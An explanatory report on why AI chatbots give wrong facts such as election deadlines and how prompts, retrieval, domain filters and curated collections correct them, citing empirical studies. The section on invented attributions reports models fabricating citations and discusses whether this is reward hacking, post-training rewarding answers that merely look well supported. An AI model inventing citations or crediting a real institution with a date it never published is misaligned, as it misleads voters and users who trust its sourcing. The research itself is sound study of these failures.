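# Correcting factual errors in AI models by telling them to rely on official sources

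## Background: where factual errors come from and what a correction can act on

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer factual questions in fluent prose, but some of what they state is false. A user who notices an error can object, supply the right answer, or tell the assistant to rely on an official source. The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the assistant, can also write such an instruction in advance. Each of these remedies is a sentence or two of plain language, but they act on different parts of the system and last for very different lengths of time.

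In an invented example, a voter asks an assistant for the last day to register for an election, and the assistant says 1 March. The correct date, published on the electoral commission's website, is 15 March. Someone who gets the assistant's answer on 5 March will conclude that it is too late to register.

Chatbots made errors of this kind before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some in the more dangerous direction of giving deadlines that were too late. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) includes an exchange in which Claude gave Michigan registration deadlines later than the true ones. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a Pennsylvania deadline for requesting a mail ballot that was a week too late. The frequency of such errors depends a good deal on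 the product and the questions. Research for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, described by NPR, found that 13.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate in October. Anthropic objected that some of the testing used its programming interface, where some safeguards may be inactive; the nonprofit replied that its own comparison with the web version gave similar results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no verifiable factual error in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google AI early in the year, although many of the Google responses were bare lists of links.

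### How a model arrives at a date

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns input text into output text. Its context is all the text it processes for one answer: instructions, the conversation so far, any documents. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the step repeats. With θ for the weights, c for the context and y₁ … yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

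p(y₁ … yₙ | c; θ) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

If the model assigns "1 March" a higher probability than "15 March", a correction has to change either the context c or the parameters θ, because the model's probabilities depend only on these.

A model's stored knowledge, also called parametric knowledge, is what it can state from its weights alone, without being given a document. This knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, in which the model learns the statistics of a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The weights contain no table of facts where somebody could find the registration deadline and edit it.

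The context combines text from several sources. The operator writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. The user writes questions and objections. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software also fetches documents from the web or a private collection and adds them to the context for the model to answer from. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) explains that developers use RAG because models relying only on their stored knowledge often fabricate information.

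### Four origins of a wrong answer

A registration deadline is the sort of fact that models learn badly. No pattern lets anyone work out that the date is 15 March and not 1 March; somebody chose it, and the model either picked it up in training or did not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary and derive a floor for the errors they cause. Their argument starts from the observation that producing only true statements is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones, because anyone can use a generating model as a sorter by checking whether it gives a statement a high enough probability. Where no pattern separates true dates from false ones, the sorter fails on dates absent from its training, and so the generator must too. For arbitrary facts they show that, with probability of at least 99%,

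error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point, as is the third with a billion examples. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once in the training text, a well-calibrated model should therefore get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it occurs many times in the training text.

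The floor applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Post-training could teach it to decline to answer when unsure, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting uncertainty. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

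A model may give a wrong answer even when its weights contain the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could answer four differently phrased questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they did not reason before answering. Similarly, in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), supplying only the first token of the right answer corrected a large share of the errors made by 16 open models, though a first token reveals much of an answer as short as a date. Calderon and colleagues' figures probably overstate how well a model would do on a local deadline, since they chose facts that appear in Wikipedia and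 do not change with time. Prompting may help a model recall 15 March if the date is somewhere in its weights, but otherwise the date has to come from the context.

The answer "1 March" may have been correct at the last election. A model's training text ends at a cutoff date and doesn't cover later changes. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) cautions that when users forget this, a model may blend outdated information into otherwise sound reasoning. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes answers that were once true (stale recall) from answers that were never true (confabulation). When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the small model Llama-2-7B-Chat named Tuchel, a former coach. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named a man who appears nowhere in the club's record of coaches. The model's confidence does not separate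 the two kinds of error, but a simple classifier trained on internal activations did so in six open-weight models with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. None of these is a current system, and a voter using a chat window has no such classifier.

A model can learn a new fact and still answer with the old one. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 of them knew of the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Starting the question with a post-reform date raised that share to as much as 100%. The models had learned the new provinces, but the ordinary wording of the question led them to answer with the old ones.

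Retrieval can also lead to a wrong date. The search may return the commission's page for the previous election, a page about a different region, or a forum post. It may also find the right page, but the software cuts the passage before the model processes it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists this separately as a packing failure.

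Even when the right page reaches the model, the model may misread it. Suppose the commission lists 1 March as the day postal-vote applications open and 15 March as the registration deadline, and the assistant takes the date from the wrong line. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this misinterpretation and distinguishes it from cases where the model answers from stored knowledge despite the documents. Of 200 errors that *FAIR-RAG* (2025) examined in one system, 32.5% were retrieval failures, and in 31.0% the correct evidence reached the model but the answer was still wrong. Most of those questions required facts from several documents, so the near-even split may not hold for a simple lookup.

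Retrieval can also introduce knowledge conflicts, in which two documents in the context contradict each other or a document contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Schuster and colleagues note that outdated pages, ambiguous names and deliberate falsehoods all cause conflicts between documents. A 2024 taxonomy by Xu and colleagues, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) uses, adds a third kind, inconsistency within the stored knowledge. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), this inconsistency shows up when a model answers differently phrased questions differently, as happened with the Vietnamese addresses.

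A user can seldom tell from the answer alone where an error came from. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models with web search switched on voter questions about ten US states. They coded 6% of the English answers as outdated and another 6% as inaccurate in some other way. They had picked the states partly because the rules there had recently changed. An answer that gives the previous election's date could have come from the model's weights or from an old page that the search found.

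### Official sources and reliable ones

An official source is a body formally responsible for a fact, such as an electoral commission or a statistics office, together with what it publishes. A reliable source, official or not, has a good record of accuracy on the matter in question. For voting rules the two are usually the same because, as States United explains, the office that publishes a registration deadline also administers it, so a change appears there first.

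An official source can be wrong about something that an unofficial source has right. Vietnam's National Statistics Office published a table that matches old wards, the smallest administrative units, to new ones. Phan and Nguyen checked its more than 10,500 pairs against the resolutions that made the changes and found three wrong codes and one missing pair. An open-source address converter contained the missing pair, but 32 of its own pairs contradicted the resolutions, so the official table was still much the better source overall. The deadline example assumes that the commission's page is correct, but official pages can be wrong, out of date or counterfeit.

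### Six ways to replace 1 March with 15 March

The voter, the operator and the developer can each do something about the wrong date.

| Correction | Part of the system it touches | What it supplies | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's wrong" | Context | An objection, with no date and no source | The rest of the conversation |
| "It is 15 March" | Context | The date, without evidence | The rest of the conversation |
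| "Use the electoral commission's information" | Context, and the search if the assistant has one | The name of a source, without the date | The rest of the conversation |
| Pasting the commission's page | Context | The date and the text around it | The rest of the conversation |
| A standing rule in the system prompt | Context of every conversation in that service | Usually a source to prefer, without the date | Until the operator changes the rule |
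| Retraining | Weights | Training examples that contain or imply the date | As long as that version of the model is in use |

In ordinary use, nothing a voter types changes the model's weights. A correction persists within a conversation because the software resends the earlier messages each time the model answers, though it may drop the oldest ones in a very long conversation. A new conversation starts without the earlier messages. Some assistants keep notes about a user and insert them into later contexts. De la Fuente and colleagues, who tested without any such history, caution that stored personal details and earlier chats shape the answers real users get. A correction remembered this way is still text in the context. A system-prompt rule applies to everyone who uses one service, but not to people who use the same model through another. Retraining requires control of the weights, which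 usually only the developer has, though anyone can retrain a model whose weights have been released.

The effect of an instruction to use the commission's information depends on what the assistant can access. An assistant with search can fetch the commission's page, and the instruction may change which documents enter the context. Without search or a supplied document, the assistant has only the commission's name and must produce the date from the same stored knowledge that gave 1 March.

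The effect of a correction also depends on where the error came from. "That's wrong" doesn't include the right date, so the model can get to 15 March only if that date is already in its weights or context, or by a lucky guess. "It is 15 March" supplies a date whatever caused the error, but that date will be wrong if the user is mistaken. Pasting the page supplies the right information if the model never learned the fact, if the fact has changed, or if a search returned a bad result. If the model already had the right page and misread it, pasting the page gives it the same text again.

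Each of these corrections needs three separate tests. The first is whether the answer improves. The assistant should now give 15 March and should not abandon other answers that were right. The second is whether the model's stored knowledge changes, which requires asking again with the correction out of the context. The third is whether the correction also affects answers to a related question, such as whether a person can still register on 10 March, answers in the same voter's next session, or answers to a different voter who asks the next morning.

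## Naming a source the model cannot look up

When the voter types "use the electoral commission's information" into an assistant that has no search tool or document, naming the commission makes the assistant more likely to write the kind of text that appeared with that name in training. If it learned to associate the commission's wording with 15 March, its answer may change to that date, which is correct. But it may also reply "According to the electoral commission, the deadline is 1 March", repeating the old error and attributing it to the commission.

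### "According to" prompting

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *According to* and named it after the phrase journalists use to attribute information to a source. They added an instruction such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to a question and measured whether the response contained more of Wikipedia's text. They used no retrieval, so any quotation had to come from the model's weights.

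Their measure, QUIP-Score (short for quoted information precision), is the share of a response's character sequences that occur word for word in a reference corpus. For a response Y and a corpus C,

QUIP(Y; C) = Σ 1[g occurs in C] / (number of sequences g in Y)

where the sum runs over every 25-character sequence g in Y, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Twenty-five characters is about five words. The sequences overlap, so a response of L characters has L − 24 of them.

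Suppose the only relevant sentence in a corpus is "The deadline for voter registration is 15 March." A model answers "The deadline for voter registration is 1 March." That answer has 47 characters and therefore 23 sequences. The first 16 fall within "The deadline for voter registration is 1", which both sentences share, and the other seven do not appear in the corpus. The answer gives the wrong date but scores 16/23, or about 0.70. If the corpus also included the previous election's page, with the same sentence but 1 March as the date, the wrong answer would score a perfect 1.

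To check the measure, Weller and colleagues scored whole Wikipedia articles, which averaged 99.9%, and random documents from a large public training corpus, which averaged 17%. They also read 200 generated answers, 50 from each quarter of the scale, and found hallucinations in 20% of the answers in the lowest quarter and 6% in the highest. Answers that quoted more were therefore less likely to contain hallucinations, at least in this small sample.

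The main experiment tested many prompt wordings on a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Some pointed to Wikipedia ("grounding" prompts) and others away from it ("anti-grounding" prompts). The table shows results for a selection of these prompts on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Accuracy is the percentage of short answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

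| Instruction added to the question | QUIP-Score, Natural Questions | Accuracy, Natural Questions | Accuracy, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
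| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |

The Reddit instruction reduced quotation from Wikipedia well below the level with no instruction, so the effect depends on which source the prompt names, not just on the prompt being longer. Accuracy changed much less than quotation did, and not always in the same direction. The plain "according to" wording raised accuracy by between one and two percentage points, while the wording that produced the most quotation lowered it by 1.2 points on TriviaQA. The prompt written as if a search had already happened did worst, lowering accuracy by 5.3 points on one dataset and 7.7 on the other.

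An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gained more, going from 24.3% to 29.3% on Natural Questions and from 68.2% to 71.8% on TriviaQA. Weller and colleagues report improvements of 5–105% across models, but these are relative changes, and the large ones are in quotation. The 105% figure is for FLAN-T5 XXL, an open Google model, whose QUIP-Score on long explanations rose from 14.9 to 30.6. For the smaller models, including FLAN-T5, the researchers obtained the short answer first and added the source instruction only when asking for an explanation, so the instruction could not correct the answer. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-4 only on long explanations, where its QUIP-Score rose from 21.0 to 24.7.

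The method also worked with more specialised sources. Telling ChatGPT to rely on the US tax code raised its QUIP-Score against the code from 4.4 to 13.3 and its accuracy on tax cases from 52% to 55%. With PubMed, the index of biomedical papers, accuracy rose by about a point on two medical question sets.

Smaller models quoted no more with the instruction than without it, and ChatGPT quoted more when the people or things in the question and answer often appeared together in training text. A deadline that one regional office sets for one election appears in few places, so the instruction probably helps less with the voter's question than with a quiz question.

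### Why a source name can have any effect

A model can learn to associate a source with a kind of text if the two appear together in its training data. Researchers have tested this by attaching source labels to training documents.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, which let them calculate how many bits of fact each model had stored. In one experiment, only an eighth of the training text was useful biographies. The rest described 100 million other invented people, each mentioned so rarely that the models could learn almost nothing about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, this junk text reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of about 20. They then put one special token at the start of every useful biography, as one might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The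 reduction shrank to a factor of 2, and with 300 exposures it disappeared. Nothing in the training marked the token as a sign of quality, yet the models learned to store facts from the labelled text in preference to the rest.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real web pages rather than invented people. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without domain names. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 across ten standard tests. A model trained without domain names scored 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. They had the resources to run each experiment only once.

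They then put a web address in front of the test questions, which is close to what an "according to" prompt does. The address of a trivia site raised the labelled model's score on a common-sense test from 54.7 to 60.9, while the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped, so a prompt can steer the model towards quiz-like text without a real source behind the name. The same could happen with a made-up body that sounds official.

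The names did not need to be meaningful during training. Random strings in place of domain names gave the same average, which suggests that the labels help by grouping documents from the same source. Labels that group too broadly seem to help less. Gao and colleagues saw about half the gain with endings such as "org", and *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels sped up learning. In experiments with artificial languages, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short context.

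These experiments only partly explain the ChatGPT results. In the unlabelled model of Gao and colleagues, adding addresses to the questions barely raised the average score, from 55.7 to 55.8, although a Wikipedia address made its free-running text less toxic. Weller and colleagues compared FLAN-T5 with a version of the same base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The source instruction roughly doubled quotation in FLAN-T5 and made almost no difference in the other model. So the effect seems to need training that connects an instruction with a change in output, as well as some memory of the source. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a later method that builds this connection directly. It samples several responses from a model, ranks them by how much they quote from Wikipedia, and trains the model to prefer the ones that quote more.

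### When the model has not learned what the source says

Prompts that name a source sometimes produce text that is irrelevant to the question. Weller and colleagues asked GPT-J, a small open model, to complete Smokey Bear's slogan about preventing forest fires. Without an instruction to use Wikipedia, it answered "Only you can see me". With the instruction, it answered "Only you can remember" and added an explanation of human memory that overlapped more with Wikipedia.

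If a fact was never in the training text, naming its source cannot supply it. *CLADE* (2026) suggests that a small model knows little beyond what it has probably read. It tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on drug facts, such as which of five diseases a drug treats. When the drug's Wikipedia article did not name the disease, the model chose correctly 25.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. After correcting for lucky guesses, this means it knew about 6% of the facts, or (0.251 − 0.200)/(1 − 0.200). The larger Qwen2.5-7B had 3.7 times higher odds of knowing a fact if the article named the disease exactly. Both models are small, and Wikipedia is only a stand-in for their training data. A systematic review of clinical systems, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, similarly concluded that changing the prompt could not make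 up for medical knowledge the model lacked.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Weller and colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest newer test, *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical cases in which an American guideline and one from another country or from Europe recommend different imaging. For example, American protocols for acute stroke favour a quick CT scan, while French ones favour an early MRI. They gave the cases to OpenAI's o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1, first with no guideline named and then with the instruction to answer "using the [name of the guideline] guideline".

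With no guideline named, each model followed the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 cases. When the researchers named the non-American guideline, o3 followed it in 11 cases and the other two models in 9. At most three of each model's answers could have matched that guideline before, so naming it changed some answers, but about two-thirds were still wrong. Naming the American guideline did not help either: the models followed it in 23 to 26 cases, slightly fewer than the 27 with no guideline named. When the researchers attached the full text of the non-American guideline, the models followed it in 24 to 27 cases. The models could evidently apply the guideline when they had the text, but without it they either didn't know its content or couldn't recall it.

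Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the dominance of American medical text in training data, which is plausible, though they could not inspect the data. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, did even worse, following the named non-American guideline in one case out of 30 when prompted in English. Newer models have since replaced the three general models, and thirty cases is a small test. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, another 2026 study, also names a guideline for abnormal cervical screening results in its prompts. However, it changes the output format at the same time, so it cannot isolate the effect of naming the guideline.

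This result is discouraging for voters outside the best-documented jurisdictions, because a model trained on far more text about one country's rules may present those rules as another country's.

### Invented attributions

A user who asks for an official source often wants a citation as well, and a model without search has to produce that from its weights too. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten commercial models for scholarly references and checked 69,557 of them against three databases. The share that did not exist ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little high, since a check of 75 supposedly fabricated references found 8 real ones. Every model's fabrication rate was 12 to 24 percentage points higher for recent work than for classic work, which suggests that citations for current information, such as a deadline,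 are also more likely to be fabricated.

Naser also asked the same questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. He concludes that requesting references causes the fabrication. However, his software only counted strings with features such as a journal name or an identifier, so it would have missed a loose attribution such as "according to the electoral commission".

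Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested newer systems, with releases up to May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, and was 35.3% across the five models released in 2026. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was right only about half the time. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented.

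Post-training may be part of the reason models fabricate citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open-weight models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, some only pretrained and some also post-trained. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models and lowered it somewhat in the others, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. With three more models the difference was 41.5 points, although one of the added pretrained-only models also fabricated more when asked. Asking for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result. One possible reason is that post-training rewards answers that look well supported, and a fake citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who does not check. Naboulsi calls this explanation possible but unproven,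 because models that were simply following the request would produce the same pattern.

All these studies count references to papers that do not exist. The voter faces a slightly different risk, which is that the model may credit a real institution with a date it never published. No test seems to measure how often that happens when a prompt names the institution. The guideline experiment is the closest, since a clinician who had asked for the French recommendation would naturally assume the answer was the French one.

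A model that lacks the source's content could also decline to answer. When Naboulsi added a line permitting this, the models almost never declined. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, responding that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details, but 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Of the other 25 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 declined more than 3% of the requests.

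## Telling a model with search to prefer official sources

Telling an assistant to use the electoral commission's information can help more if the assistant has a search tool, because it can then look up the deadline. The instruction can still affect only the steps the model controls, not how the search engine ranks pages or what the commission has published.

### From the question to the citation

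In many assistants, the model decides whether to search. De la Fuente and colleagues gave all six of their models web search, yet some answers contained no citations, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. Asking for an official source may help by making the model more likely to search.

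When a model searches, an instruction to prefer official sources can lead it to include the commission's name in the query or limit the search to the commission's website. Otherwise the query mostly follows the user's question, and the kind of question affects the kind of source. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked ordinary voter questions, government sites supplied 60% of the citations. When they asked leading questions about disputed claims, the models relied more on other sources, including news media, which supplied 40%. NPR describes a similar shift towards less trustworthy websites when researchers asked chatbots about attacks on candidates by their opponents.

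The search engine then ranks pages that match the query. It normally receives the query but not the system prompt, so an operator's preference for official sources can change the ranking only by changing the query. If the commission's page is missing from the engine's index, or ranks far below other pages, the model may never process it.

The preference most directly affects which search results the model opens. The model has each result's title and address, so it can pick the commission's page over a forum post. It may still open several pages that disagree, and then it must choose between them as it writes.

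Telling a model to prefer official pages does little to stop it from misreading a page or leaving something out. Utah, for example, requires voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials will still count a ballot without them if they can verify the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those explained that a verified signature could make up for missing digits.

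Citations do not always support the answer. States United describes research for the *New York Times* in which 37% to 56% of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, cited sources that did not back up their claims. The research used general questions, not election questions.

An assistant can cite mostly official pages and still often give voters wrong or incomplete answers, so counting official citations is a poor way to judge accuracy. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's were to government sites, but the two models gave accurate and complete English answers at similar rates, 89% and 84%. The other four models took more than half their citations from government sites, but only 61–66% of their answers were accurate and complete. Because the test compares different models, it doesn't show whether using more official pages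 would make any one of them more accurate.

### A preference, a filter and a closed collection

An operator can restrict a model to official sources instead of only asking it to prefer them. With a hard domain filter, the search software removes every result that isn't from a list of permitted websites before the model can open it. A curated corpus replaces the open web with a closed collection of documents the operator has vetted.

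| Method | What enforces it | Where it acts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written preference | The model's compliance with the instruction | The query, the choice of pages and the citations | The model can open and cite anything the search returns |
| Hard domain filter | The search software | The results, before the model processes them | Permitted sites may have only old or irrelevant pages, or none |
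| Curated corpus | The operator's choice of documents | The collection that the software searches | The collection may lack the answer or be out of date |

In the voter's case, a filter that permits only the commission's website would exclude the forum post but still allow the commission's page for the previous election, which gives 1 March. If the filter leaves no results, the model may answer from stored knowledge unless the operator has also told it to decline. With any of the three methods, the model can still find the correct page and take the date from the wrong line.

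### The Evrópuvefur comparison

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared a written preference for official sources with a curated corpus in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They tested Evrópuvefur, a service run by the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union in Icelandic. The government funds it, but its editorial control is independent. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the EU, and the university was reviving the service after more than a decade of little activity.

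The service was not yet public, so there were no real users' questions to test. Instead, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 287 questions from passages of the Icelandic debate. A system built on Google's Gemini models then answered each question in two modes:

- In the curated mode, software retrieved the closest matches from about 670 expert-written articles, and the researchers instructed the model to base its answer on them. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013.
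- In the web mode, the model ran its own searches. The researchers gave it a long list of trusted domains to prefer, including EU institutions, Icelandic government bodies and statistics offices. They also told it to prefer these to blogs and opinion columns, and not to use partisan sites as evidence for factual claims. Nothing in the software enforced the list.

Five paid reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, evaluated 449 of the 574 answers. They scored each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it was accurate and whether it answered the question. Separately, they flagged individual sources they considered unfit to cite.

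The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined (35%) and in 16 of the 262 curated answers (6%). This difference does not measure how much more trustworthy the curated sources were, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant but could flag a curated article only as outdated. The options differed because editors had already vetted the curated collection.

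Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In 77 written comments, the most common objections were to partisan outlets (17 comments), opinion pieces (16) and second-hand reports where the answer could have cited the original source (15). The researchers had instructed the model to avoid most of these kinds of sources. About one citation in ten was flagged, but the average web answer cited nearly six sources, so many answers contained at least one flagged source.

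Most of the flags are one reviewer's judgement, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers. The reviewers also knew which mode each answer came from, because they had to look at the sources.

A reader would have had difficulty spotting the answers with flagged sources, because they addressed the question about as often as the other web answers (90% against 93%) and kept to the topic about as often (90% against 95%). With only 65 answers that had a flagged source, the test could have missed modest differences. But in their overall editorial judgement, the reviewers considered only 47% of these answers publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of the others.

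### Coverage against trust

Reviewers judged that the web mode answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the curated mode. They reviewed both modes' answers to 179 of the questions. For 82 of these, only the web answer addressed the question, and for eight, only the curated answer did.

The curated mode did badly mainly because the collection ended in 2013. It left 59% of questions about positions in the current debate unanswered. The researchers had told the model to say when the articles did not contain enough information, and it did so in 87% of the curated answers that failed to address the question. By contrast, the models in Naboulsi's citation test almost never declined, even when allowed to. One possible reason is that a model can compare a question with the articles in its context more easily than it can detect a gap in its own stored knowledge.

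Because a refusal also fails several other criteria, the overall scores understate the quality of the curated answers. Reviewers judged 80.7% of web answers and 71.0% of curated answers factually accurate. Among answers that addressed the question, they judged 85% of web answers and 89% of curated answers accurate, a difference small enough to be chance. They considered 72% of these web answers and 87% of these curated answers publishable with minor edits. But the two groups contain different questions, and the curated group leaves out those that a 2013 archive could not answer. Neither comparison establishes which mode is more accurate on the same questions.

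Einarsson and colleagues call this a coverage–trust trade-off. The open web nearly always has a page on the subject, but experts would object to some of those pages. A vetted collection has better sources but cannot answer every question. A low answer rate is not necessarily worse for the user. A voter can telephone the commission if the model gives no date, but may not realise there is a reason to call if it gives the wrong one.

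The trade-off was unusually severe here because the collection was 13 years old. An electoral commission that updates its pages before each election should cover its own deadlines much better. The researchers also suggest adding Evrópuvefur's articles to the sources recommended in the web mode, a combination nobody has tested yet. They deliberately left the articles off the list for this test, and reviewers noticed several web answers that cited a weaker source although a good Evrópuvefur article existed.

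### What the trusted-domain list changed

Every web answer the reviewers examined came from a prompt with the trusted-domain list, so the flags cannot show whether the list helped. To find out, Einarsson and colleagues put the 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro twice more in April 2026, first with the full web prompt and then without its section on choosing sources. Of the 574 requests, 549 produced an answer.

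Adding the section raised the share of citations to listed domains from 12% (of 1,330) to 21% (of 1,183), so roughly four in five still went to other domains. The average answer had about 0.9 citations to listed domains, up from 0.6, and 3.4 to other domains, down from 4.3.

Some of those citations were consistent with the instruction. The prompt allowed other reputable sources where the list did not cover the subject, and many of the questions concerned an Icelandic political debate that EU institutions and statistics offices would seldom discuss. The list also omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, and Vísir, a large news site, so the model's 50 citations of RÚV and 107 of Vísir in the run with the list all counted as outside it.

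The test therefore measured compliance with a list, not accuracy. The score fell for a citation to a good RÚV report and rose for one to an outdated page on an EU website. Nobody reviewed the sources or the facts in these answers, so the rise from 12% to 21% does not show that any answer became more accurate. The removed section also contained the advice about blogs and partisan sites, so the result does not isolate the effect of the list.

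Enforcing the list with a filter would bring compliance to 100%, but lists of domains separate good sources from bad ones only crudely. Vísir publishes both its own journalism and opinion pieces from the public, and in the expert review, every Vísir page flagged as untrustworthy was an opinion piece. A domain filter has to either allow both or block both. Einarsson and colleagues propose having a second model check each cited page against written criteria. They have not tested this, and it would add to the cost of every answer. They also caution that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it.

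Changing the output format seems to have affected the choice of news sources more than the list did. In the expert review, the model wrote its references in ordinary text, while in the test of the list it had to return them in a separate, structured form. The model, questions and search tool were the same, and the prompts were nearly identical. Across the 287 ordinary-text answers, the system never cited RÚV and relied heavily on Útvarp Saga, an outlet that has a nationalist-leaning audience and drew more flags than any other. In the structured format, it cited RÚV 50 times and Útvarp Saga 10 times, and these counts were the same with and without the list.

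The researchers ran the two versions a few days apart, so changes in the search results may explain part of the difference. Still, an operator cannot assume that a source preference tested in one configuration will work the same in another. The test also covered only one model and one fairly small language, and nobody appears to have repeated it on a newer system.

### Wrong answers from official text

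GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, uses a curated corpus far larger than Evrópuvefur's. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, released it in the GOV.UK app without publicity in March 2026 and launched it officially in May. According to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026), people can use it instead of searching 80,000 pages of guidance. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users that month, though they had to opt in to use the chatbot.

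The Government Digital Service (GDS) restricts its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, to guidance published on GOV.UK and uses Anthropic's Claude models to write the answers. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% in the earliest test. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, so one that covers only part of the question counts as inaccurate. GDS reports that inaccurate answers are often incomplete in this way, but it does not give separate figures for incomplete and false answers.

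The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% refers only to the answers it gives, it answers about 79% of in-scope questions accurately (0.88 × 0.90). GDS says the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no scores for those assistants.

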